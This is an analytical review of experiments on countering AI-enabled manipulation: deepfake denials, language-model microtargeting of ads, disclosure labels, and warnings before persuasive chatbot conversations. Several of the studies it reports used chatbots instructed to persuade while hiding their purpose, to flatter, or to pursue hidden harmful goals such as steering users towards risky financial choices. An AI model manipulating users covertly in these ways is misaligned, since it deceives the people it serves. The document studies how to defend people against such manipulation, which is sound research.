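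The evidence that balanced coverage reduces fear is solid. The evidence that alarming coverage damages attitudes to democracy is weaker, because both effects were small and only just statistically significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to accumulate as people read more articles, which is plausible but untested. Calling greater support for restrictions a harm is also partly a political judgment, since some readers would consider that support a reasonable response to the facts in the article.

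The experiment also did not test whether readers of the balanced article were better at judging true and false items. In the experiment by Hoes and colleagues, news coverage made Americans doubt true statements even when it noted that misinformation is not widespread. Balance may also weaken inoculation, which relies partly on a sense of threat, because an article that makes readers feel safer could leave them less prepared. That risk would be acceptable for a rare technique, but perhaps not for one that is spreading quickly.

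### When a wrongdoer calls a real recording fake

General distrust of video is most useful to people who want to deny a genuine recording. In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake. Distrust can also hurt innocent people. That year, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. The arresting officer had judged the video fake with what he called his "naked eye", but forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated it.

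*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation that a voter could make. Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of genuine recordings, and the voter believes that a share *p* of all recordings are fake. If a recording passes the detector, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is nevertheless fake:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

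The liar's dividend for a genuine recording can be measured as the probability a voter would assign to its being fake after a detector has cleared it, because a higher probability makes a denial more plausible. Suppose the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If the voter thinks 2% of recordings are fake, the dividend is about 0.5%. If alarming news coverage raises the voter's estimate to 20%, the dividend rises to about 5%, and at 50% it is about 18%, even if the actual number of fakes hasn't changed.

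Digital signatures could help, if cameras or publishers attached them to genuine recordings and forgers could not copy them. There would then be no dividend on a signed recording, but an unsigned one would look more suspicious. If 80% of genuine recordings had signatures, the dividend on an unsigned one would rise from 5% to about 22% for the voter who thinks a fifth of recordings are fake. That would encourage politicians and broadcasters to sign their recordings, but it would disadvantage a bystander who films police violence with an old phone.

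Voters may not reason like this, so experiments are a better guide to how much a politician gains from a false denial. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments for *The Liar's Dividend* between 2021 and 2022, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made embarrassing or insensitive remarks. Some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as false and misleading.

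The politician's response either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each response raised support for the politician compared with silence. The two figures come from the first experiment and a later repeat.

| Response | Scandal in writing | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | 0.19, 0.24 | not significant in either |
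| Opponents are behind it | 0.15, 0.21 | not significant, 0.14 |

False denials clearly helped the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who also read a false denial. The denials also worked better than an apology. When the scandal was shown on video, claiming that nobody can know what is true did not help the politician. Most participants still seem to have treated video as good evidence.

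It is less clear that this dividend comes from public knowledge of fakes. Schiff and colleagues found that claims of misinformation worked at least as well as a plain denial, a tactic politicians used long before deepfakes existed. The claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have supported the politician because he fought back, not because they doubted the story. The claims also generally did not lower trust in the media. None of the experiments varied how much participants knew about deepfakes, so they can't show that publicity makes false denials more effective.

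The protection that video offered may not last. The experiments ended in November 2022, and anyone can now generate a realistic video from a short description. As more people learn this, they may come to treat video as they already treat text. The Romney experiment suggests that even one warning can contribute to this change. Researchers could test this more directly by combining the two designs. They would warn a randomly chosen group about deepfakes, show everyone a genuine scandal on video, and compare how much a false denial helps the politician among people who were and weren't warned.

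Schiff and colleagues also found that a fact-check could eliminate what a liar gained from a false denial. Such a denial may therefore work best before anyone has confirmed that the recording is genuine. Newsrooms can shorten that period by keeping original files and publishing how they verified them, which gives the public a reason to believe real videos as well as doubt fake ones.

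## Telling people that a message is tailored to them

Tailoring means fitting a message to a person's traits or data, and aiming tailored ads at individuals or small groups is usually called microtargeting. Fact-checkers can expose a deepfake, but they can do little about tailoring, because every word of a tailored ad may be true. Readers can't see that the advertiser chose the wording for people like them, or that their neighbors may have received a different version, perhaps even a contradictory promise.

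Researchers have tried both teaching people to spot ads aimed at their personality and putting a notice on the ads.

### How AI automates tailoring

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five broad traits, including extraversion and openness to experience. People high in openness look for new experiences, while people low in it are more comfortable with the familiar. To use these traits, an advertiser must estimate them for each person, for instance from Facebook likes, and then write a version of the message for each type of person. Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, became notorious for saying that it could sway voters this way.

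Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think the firm most likely exaggerated, but they showed that a campaign could now automate much of the work. They gave a language model a short definition of openness and asked it to rewrite existing political ads for people high or low in it. A second model scored how well each version should appeal to open people, which is much faster than testing every ad on human readers. Personality-tailored ads written by a language model can do as well as those written by human experts. In a comparison by Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), reported in *LLM-Generated Ads*, participants preferred the model's ads 51.1% of the time.

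Simchon and colleagues published their full instructions to the model, which are detailed enough for others to use the technique. They decided that regulators' and the public's need for the evidence outweighed the risk of manipulators copying the instructions. That seems right, because the instructions are a few plain sentences that any campaign worker could have written. OpenAI's usage policies also did not forbid rewriting messages in this way, so ChatGPT had no safeguard for a manipulator to get around.

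### Small effects on ratings, smaller ones on behavior

In four studies, Simchon and colleagues had between 440 and 804 British participants rate the persuasiveness of ten political ads from 1 to 5 and fill in a questionnaire about openness. For each person and ad they calculated a mismatch:

mismatch = |z(openness of the person) − z(openness of the ad)|

With real Facebook ads, each extra standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in another. The effect was weaker for ads rewritten by AI. It was 0.03 points with ChatGPT and 0.01 with the older GPT-3, and the GPT-3 result was not statistically significant.

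To show that small effects can matter, the researchers simulated 100,000 people and estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of them. But they counted a simulated person as persuaded when that person's rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale. Someone who rates an ad 3.1 instead of 2.9 has not changed their vote, so the paper's comparison with close elections goes too far.

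*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, gives even more reason to doubt that such targeting works. It found that online traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behavior. After adjustment for flaws in the studies, the effect of the whole process, from estimating traits to changing behavior, was close to zero.

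The 5% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If a trait follows a bell curve, an advertiser who used such predictions to sort people into above and below average would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Simchon and colleagues had participants report their own personality, so their results show roughly what tailoring could achieve if the advertiser's guesses were as good as a questionnaire.

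Some earlier results were much larger. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and others (2017) reported that ads matched to people's extraversion or openness got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones. Critics replied that field studies like this one can't rule out other causes, such as Facebook's system for choosing who sees an ad. Matz and others called that explanation highly unlikely.

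Messages can also be tailored to things other than personality. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments on personalized ads in general. According to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, it found a small advantage for personalized ads and no sign of publication bias. Using more data about a person doesn't necessarily help, though. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages tailored to nine attributes were not significantly more persuasive than messages tailored to one.

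Tailoring a message to personality therefore probably adds little to the effect of a good general message, at least with the methods in these studies. A small advantage also leaves little for a warning to remove, which affects how to interpret the experiments on warnings.

### Recognizing an ad aimed at oneself

People can become much better at noticing when an ad suits their personality. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with 828 British women aged 18 to 40. The women saw ten beauty ads that Matz and others had used. Five were for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five were for introverts, such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". The women said whether each ad targeted people with their personality.

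Before judging the ads, some participants learned about extraversion and others about an unrelated trait, how readily a person takes to technology. In the first experiment, they answered a short questionnaire about the trait and then saw how they compared with 100 random people. In the second, nobody saw this comparison beforehand, and half the participants only read a description of the trait. The table shows how often participants judged the ads correctly.

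| Preparation | Extraversion | Unrelated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with feedback (first experiment) | 90% | 64% |
| Description and questionnaire (second experiment) | 83% | 67% |
| Description only (second experiment) | 72% | 70% |

Reading about extraversion made almost no difference, but answering questions about themselves helped people, even without feedback. The benefit came from self-knowledge, and knowing which trait the advertiser was using did not help by itself.

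The experiment can't show whether knowing about the technique helps, because the instructions told every participant, including the controls, that the ads targeted different personality types. It does show that people who already know about the technique also need to think about their own personality.

The 90% figure probably overstates how much skill people gained. In the feedback, the researchers told a woman "You are extraverted" and then used the same classification to mark her answers, so she already had half the solution. The 83% figure is a better estimate of what reflection alone can do, although moderately extraverted women seemed to need the feedback to improve.

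Participants in the experiment by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues got better at telling which ads were targeted at them. Half the ads targeted the participant and half did not, and the improvement remained when the researchers used the area under the ROC curve, which separates discernment from a general tendency to call ads targeted. Few of the experiments on games and videos met that standard.

Tailored ads are harder to spot in real feeds, where an advertiser can use any trait, can combine several, and won't mention that personality is involved. As Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues acknowledge, a useful tool would have to cover the most important traits. It would also have to protect people's answers, since a website that tests personality collects the data that tailoring requires. They suggest a checklist on a printed flyer, which would avoid this problem.

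The experiments measured only recognition. A woman who correctly identifies an ad as meant for extraverts like her may like it all the more.

### A warning on the tailored ad

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) recruited people from the top and bottom 30% for openness and showed each of them 15 real political ads as plain text, without the advertiser's name. Ten ads matched the person's openness and five did not. Five of the matching ads, chosen at random, came with a pop-up that participants had to close.

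In the two later studies, the pop-up said that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting. The pop-up in the first study also explained the practice and its dangers, but in the later studies that explanation was in the instructions. Participants rated each ad on a 5-point scale. The table shows the results in points, with 95% confidence intervals for the warning.

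| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Advantage of tailored ads | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Reduction from the warning | 0.026 (−0.044 to 0.097) | 0.033 (−0.039 to 0.106) | 0.063 (0.001 to 0.126) |
| Share of the advantage removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and barely. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning "had no meaningful impact on persuasiveness". Their paper's title makes a weaker claim, that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage, and the evidence for that is good. The stronger claim depends on an equivalence test, which is used to judge whether an effect is small enough to treat as zero.

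Such a test needs a limit below which an effect is treated as negligible. Carrella and colleagues used their software's default, a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings, or 0.126 points. That limit is too large for an effect as small as tailoring's. It equals 59% of the advantage of tailored ads in Study 1, 85% in Study 2a and 74% in Study 2b. In Study 2b, the warning counted as having practically no effect even though the test's 90% confidence interval included a reduction of up to 0.115 points, about two-thirds of the advantage.

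The same problem weakens their claim that the samples were large enough. They calculate that each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the ratings of tailored ads. But that is a fall of about 0.14 points, which is most of the tailored ads' advantage. Judging by the confidence intervals in the table, each study would probably have failed to detect the effect of a warning that removed a quarter of it.

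Averaging the three studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives the tailored ads an advantage of about 0.18 points. The warning reduced that advantage by an estimated 0.04 points, or roughly a quarter, with a 95% interval from just above zero to about 0.08 points. This is a rough calculation, and it treats the studies as independent although they drew on the same pool of ads. It suggests that the warning probably helped a little, but it doesn't show whether removing a quarter of a small effect justifies interrupting people with a pop-up.

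The design may also have hidden part of the benefit. Every participant saw both warned and unwarned ads, and the instructions said that some tailored ads would come without a pop-up. Anyone who became suspicious could have rated all the ads lower, and comparing warned with unwarned ads would not reveal that. Carrella and colleagues ran a pilot with separate groups, in which the warning lowered ratings slightly but not significantly. They estimated that the pilot had only a 25% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for.

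### Ratings and real persuasion

All these results are ratings of how persuasive an ad seems. Nobody measured people's opinions on the issue before and after they saw the ad. Carrella and colleagues defend using ratings by citing research on anti-vaping ads, in which the ads people rated as more persuasive also did more to reduce their later susceptibility to vaping.

But a disclosure can change how people rate a chatbot without changing how much it influences them. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual reality headsets talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot secretly received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Halfway through the session, the researchers told participants that it could read these signals. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes shifted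 towards its position about as much as before. The sample was tiny, and the disclosure always came in the middle, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings. Likewise, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without making them less susceptible to its advice.

If the same happens with tailored ads, the pop-up may protect people less than the quarter it seems to remove would suggest. It could also protect them more, since someone can admire a well-written ad and still resist it. Asking participants about the policy instead of the ad would settle this, but the experiment would need many more people, because single ads rarely shift political opinions much.

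### When disclosure repels and when it reassures

A third set of experiments, reported in Kim, Barasz and John's *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), found that disclosure can lower interest in an ad considerably, or raise it, depending on which practice it reveals. The researchers first asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways of choosing ads. People objected more to a company using their activity on other websites than their activity on its own site, and more to traits the company had inferred than to facts they had given it. Kim and colleagues compare using activity from other websites to a friend passing on a secret, and inferring traits to a friend speculating aloud about one's weight.

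Researchers have tested notices that tell people why they are seeing an ad. In one experiment, 449 Americans browsed a list of films and saw an ad for an invented online bookstore. Everyone saw the same ad, but the explanation beside it varied. Average interest in the store, on a 7-point scale, was 3.87 with no explanation, 3.56 when the notice said the ad was based on clicks on the same site, and 2.83 when it said the clicks came from another site. In a similar experiment with an art gallery, interest averaged 2.96 with no explanation, 3.10 when the notice said the ad was based on what people had said about themselves, and 2.52 when it said the ad was based on what the company had inferred about them.

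Reporting the first result, The Intercept said people were "about 24 percent less likely to be interested". The figure is actually the drop in the average rating compared with the other two groups, so it is a poor measure of how many people lost interest. Still, a drop of 0.7 to 1 point is large compared with the few hundredths of a point in the pop-up studies.

Disclosing acceptable practices had the opposite effect on sites that people trusted. On a loyalty program's rewards site, with 9,079 users, changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate from 9% to 10%. On a second such site, "Recommended based on what you’ve shared with us" raised the click rate from 8% to 12% but did not increase sales. Similarly, in a survey of Facebook users, acceptable explanations were associated with greater interest in an ad only among people who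 trusted Facebook.

These findings help explain why the pop-up had so little effect. Carrella and colleagues told participants that the personality data came from surveys they had answered on the same recruitment platform, which is one of the less objectionable sources according to Kim and colleagues. A pop-up revealing that a data broker had inferred the reader's personality from their browsing might have put people off more.

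The pop-up's wording may even have sounded like a recommendation, as Carrella and colleagues suggest, because a shop assistant might say something like "tailored to appeal to you." Research quoted by Social Media Today found that people who notice a targeted ad can treat it as a description of themselves. Someone who gets an ad for sophisticated food may start to see themselves as having sophisticated taste, and want the product more.

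A notice about the sender's purpose is harder to take as a compliment than a notice that the message is tailored. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which revealing a chatbot's persuasive intent and instructions roughly halved its effect. Nobody seems to have tried an equivalent notice for tailored ads, such as one saying that the campaign is sending other voters a different promise.

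But disclosure can put people off an ad without improving their judgment of it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, people reacted to how the company had obtained its data, which has nothing to do with whether the ad is honest. Disclosure would make people less interested in a health service that used browsing data to find those at risk of diabetes, and might make them more interested in a dishonest campaign that used only questionnaires its supporters had filled in. Kim and colleagues also showed everyone the same ad, so they measured how people react to the idea of tailoring, not whether disclosure removes the advantage of an ad that really fits the person seeing it.

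### Who writes the notice

Advertisers therefore have reason to reveal the practices that reassure people and keep quiet about the rest. Leslie John, who worked on the ad experiments, told The Intercept that firms have "a disincentive" to reveal unsavory uses of data. Facebook shows users why they are seeing an ad only if they click for an explanation. Advertisers will have the same incentive with ads inside chatbots. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study in which people often failed to notice personalized ads in a chatbot's answers, and trusted the chatbot less when the ads were labeled.

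European Union rules that have applied in full since October 2025 require political ads to carry labels with information such as who paid, how much they paid, and whether the ad was targeted, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Advertisers that use personal data to choose their audience must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. Such an explanation is closer to the notices that put people off in Kim and colleagues' experiments than to the pop-up that had little effect.

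Europeans have had little chance to react to these labels on the largest platforms. Meta announced in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) that it would stop carrying such ads, calling the requirements unworkable, and Google left the market too. It is unclear whether the disclosure rules drove them out, because the same law also restricts targeting.

The withdrawal may have affected parties unequally. Who Targets Me, which monitors online political advertising, reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election, and that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of political ad spending on the major platforms. It argues that the parties of the center lost most when the ads disappeared.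 The spending figures support that, but they don't show how many votes changed. Campaigning has meanwhile moved to ordinary posts and influencers, where voters usually learn less about who is behind a message than they did from labelled ads.

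## Warning people before they talk to a persuasive chatbot

Tailoring adds so little to an ad's effect that pop-ups on tailored ads had little influence to counter. A conversation of a few minutes with a chatbot, by contrast, can shift people's answers to a political question by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. Experiments that warn people just before such a conversation provide the most direct evidence on whether publicity about AI manipulation makes people more resistant, because participants face the actual technique and give their opinions before and after it.

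### A few sentences before the conversation

The notice that Orchinik and Rand tested takes less than half a minute to read. In it, they explained that language models can sound confident although their answers "aren't always accurate or balanced", that the models may have motives besides giving accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. They did not mention the topic of the coming conversation or reveal that this chatbot had instructions to persuade.

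In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Everyone gave their opinion before and after at least three exchanges with the chatbot. The chatbot argued against each person's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if that position was near the middle. The table shows how much further unwarned people moved towards the chatbot's position than warned people did, in points out of 100.

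| Experiment | Notice | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing policy | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 political questions | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 political questions | General, plus the chatbot's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

The housing result is clear. The other two are borderline, and the case for them rests partly on their agreement with the first.

In the last row, participants also read that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree or disagree with a particular question. This extra detail made no detectable difference (p = .86), although the data are consistent with a difference of roughly 3 points either way. Extra detail made no difference in the older forewarning experiments either.

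The general notice may also have partly worked as a specific warning. Someone who reads about manipulative chatbots a few seconds before researchers introduce them to a chatbot can guess that it may try to manipulate them.

### Why a cut of half is only two points

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8 to 59.5). In points, their pooled estimate is a reduction of only 2.06 (0.73 to 3.40), about a quarter of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved on average. A 48.1% reduction from 8.42 would be about 4 points.

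Both figures summarize the same 32 comparisons between warned and unwarned people. Two come from the housing experiment, one for factual appeals and one for emotional ones, with about 1,000 people in each. The other 30 cover two kinds of warning on 15 topics, with only about 27 warned and 27 unwarned people in each. An invented example with one large and one small comparison shows how the two figures can differ.

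| | Large comparison | Small comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shift without a warning | 3 points | 14 points |
| Reduction from the warning | 1.5 points (50%) | 7 points (50%) |
| Standard error of the reduction | 0.5 points | 6 points |

A meta-analysis weights results in proportion to one over the square of the standard error, so more precise results count more. Here the large comparison gets more than a hundred times the weight of the small one, so the pooled reduction is about 1.5 points. The shifts without a warning, 3 and 14 points, are too far apart to be chance variation around one number. A random-effects model, which allows for real differences between comparisons, therefore weights them almost equally and gives an average of about 8. As a result, the pooled reduction is only a fifth of the average shift, even though the warning halved the shift in both comparisons.

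The percentage is therefore the better summary if warnings remove a similar share of any shift. The 32 comparisons are consistent with that, since they differed no more than chance would predict. But the percentage is less exact than its interval suggests, for two reasons, one of which could make it too high and the other too low.

- If the unwarned people in a small comparison happen to move a lot, the warning appears to remove a larger percentage. Dividing by that larger shift also makes the percentage look more precise, so the comparison gets more weight. This tends to exaggerate the pooled percentage.
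- People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed such people towards the middle, so some of the 8.42 points is not persuasion at all, and no warning could remove it. This makes the warnings look weaker than they are.

"About half" is a fair reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found a reduction of about half, and their experiment shows which part of a warning matters.

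### What an AI label leaves out

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not have the same effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025) showed people messages about public policies and told them that an AI had written the message, that a human had, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who got a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change their attitudes, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

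Earlier results were mixed. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people in one experiment judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people considered a source less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a label with a warning of intent in a single experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them with facts and to keep that goal secret. A third got no notice. Another third saw a card and a banner with the European Union's badge for AI-generated content. The rest saw the same card with the position the chatbot would argue for, part of its actual instructions, and a notice that it had been told to hide its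 purpose.

| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

The label gave people no new information, since 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Of those who got no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Knowing that a speaker is a machine is also no reason to doubt its arguments, because a chatbot may well be giving a balanced account. People do have a reason for doubt if they know that somebody told the chatbot to argue for one side, because it has then left out the facts that point the other way, even though every fact it offers may be true.

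People who knew the intent reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. Their views shifted less on all 60 issues, though these were issues on which chatbots had persuaded people effectively in the past. There was no sign that the protection depended on whether people already favored the policy. This adds to the older forewarning experiments, which tested only messages that contradicted people's views.

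Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Given these results, the rule probably does very little against persuasion by a chatbot that everyone already recognizes as an AI.

The card revealed nothing that would help a manipulator. It included the instructions that stated the chatbot's goal and told it not to mention that goal, but left out the longer advice on how to persuade. Orchinik and Rand got a similar proportional reduction from a notice with no details. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different countries, models and issues, but neither gives any reason to think that the public needs to see the persuasion advice in order to resist.

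Warnings of bias can also fail. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Williams-Ceci and others, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on societal issues, among the evidence that influence can persist even when people know the text may be biased. One possible reason is that users think of text written with an assistant as their own, so even after a warning they are less likely to argue with it than with a chatbot that makes a case.

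### When the chatbot is right

Resisting a chatbot is good only if the chatbot is misleading. Orchinik and Rand chose contested questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and the chatbot relied on facts in half of the housing conversations, so some of the change that the notice prevented may have been learning.

The notice lowered people's reported trust in generative AI in general by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not significant (95% interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). The researchers take this as a sign that the protection was at least partly specific to political persuasion. But a person can still trust AI in general and learn less from the next conversation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test how the notice affects persuasion by accurate or helpful AI.

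DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with a different kind of warning. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1, instructed not to deceive, then tried to persuade each person of the view most academic economists hold. Among people who got no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

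Others first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.93 points, 23% less than among people who got no warning. A stronger warning added donations and public statements linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party, with a photograph of him beside one of its leaders. Agreement in this group fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than with no warning. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34.4% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger one. The stronger warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations) and made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

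The researchers used only authentic photographs and facts about the chief executive. Accurate publicity can therefore protect a false belief if it gives people a reason to dismiss whoever is correcting them.

A fourth group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and that people should treat them as helpful tools rather than final authorities. Both partisan warnings interfered with the correction significantly more than this notice did. Orchinik and Rand's notice has a similar tone, so it may interfere less with learning accurate information than the partisan warnings did. But their notice also mentions that models can be instructed to manipulate, and that part probably makes people resist. Testing their exact wording with an honest chatbot would show how much learning it prevents.

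### Changed opinions or changed answers

Warned participants know what the researchers are worried about, and some may report less change than they feel because they don't want to look gullible. The first housing question appeared both before and after the conversation, which made it easy for participants to repeat their earlier answer.

There is little evidence about how warnings affect what people do. In the housing experiment, the donation choice makes up only a fifth of the total score. It also isn't safe to infer actions from attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were unrelated to their effects on behavior such as signing a petition. Conversations that relied on information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behavior. If that holds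 generally, a warning could halve the change in people's stated opinions without affecting what they do.

The best evidence that warned people resist comes from what they typed. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they had not simply lost interest or dismissed it. Participants could pretend to argue, but that takes more effort than leaving a slider where it was.

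How long the protection lasts is unknown. Orchinik and Rand asked for opinions only immediately after the conversation, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, so their results don't show whether warned people would still be closer to their original opinions than unwarned people a month later. People might remember the chatbot's facts for longer than the warning, in which case the difference between the two groups would shrink.

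The other question, which matters more for publicity, is whether a warning read today still works in a conversation next month. Experiments on short videos are discouraging, since viewers who had not practised the lesson lost nearly all of it within two days. Repeating the warning before every conversation would solve the memory problem, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people might get used to it and react less.

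### Playing a model in training

Fan and colleagues measured choices instead of opinions, and they replaced the warning with a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which the player acts as a language model going through three stages of training. In the first stage, the player predicts the next word. In the second, the player imitates sample answers, including messages that use logic and credibility to persuade someone to lose weight. In the third, the player chooses which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward, and sees how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

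Afterwards, each of the 274 American participants talked to one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, as a scammer might. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and promoted certain hotels as "featured". The table shows how many people made a payment or chose a promoted hotel.

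| Chatbot | After the video | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% of 54 | 69.2% of 52 |
| Malicious request for money | 32.4% of 34 | 26.2% of 42 |
| Hotel booking | 60.0% of 45 | 44.7% of 47 |
| All three | 59.4% of 133 | 48.2% of 141 |

After adjustment for people's background, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = .045). The share of people who were persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth, so reading the 42% as a drop in that share would exaggerate the effect.

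This is weak evidence. Comparing 59.4% with 48.2% without the adjustment gives a p-value of about .06. None of the three scenarios shows a significant effect by itself, and the groups of 34 to 54 people were too small to detect a modest one. A repeat of the experiment could easily find no effect. Participants also knew that the money was imaginary.

People who have learned to resist manipulation should still be able to respond to a good cause, and the charity appeal checks for this. Slightly fewer people agreed to donate after the tutorial than after the video, but those who did pledged more, an average of $71.81 compared with $62.54. Including people who gave nothing, the average pledge was about $50 after the tutorial and $47 after the video. For the malicious chatbot, the corresponding averages were about $11 and $20.

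Better discernment would produce this pattern, but so could chance, since only 11 people in each group paid the malicious chatbot anything. Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to appeals in general, whether honest or dishonest.

The hotel results again show that ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measuring persuasion. People who had done the tutorial followed the chatbot's recommendations less often, but rated it more persuasive (5.23 versus 4.44 on a 7-point scale) and more truthful. It is unclear what they had learned. They rated their own knowledge of AI higher, but did not rate their ability to notice when an AI is influencing them significantly higher. Neither self-rated knowledge nor trust in AI explained the tutorial's effect on their choices.

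### Flagging tactics as they appear

A notice or tutorial leaves people to spot the manipulation by themselves. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that points it out. They tested it in an experiment with 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden and harmful goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

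After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. When participants clicked on the reply, they saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and an explanation of how it might work on them and what hidden motive it might serve. They could also open a running summary of the conversation.

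People in the ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful belief. People with the new window moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% interval for the topic-adjusted difference is about 8 to 16 points. Everyone had already read three replies when the notice appeared, so protection evidently does not have to come before the conversation.

The evidence doesn't yet show that naming tactics works better than a plain warning. The new window combined several things, including a notice about manipulation and an account of the chatbot's hidden motives, and either alone might have produced much of the reduction. People may also give up harmful advice more readily than a political opinion. Smith and colleagues recommend testing the components separately.

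In the conversations with flags, 40.5% of participants' messages showed no pushback, and fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives. Participants more often disputed the advice or asked for something more specific. Those who pushed back less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but this doesn't show that pushing back protects people, because those who found the advice convincing would have had less reason to push back.

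The biggest obstacle to using such a window outside the laboratory is that it only displayed the tactic the chatbot had to record before writing each reply. A real manipulator would not provide that record, so the window would have to identify tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried to do this, two of them agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

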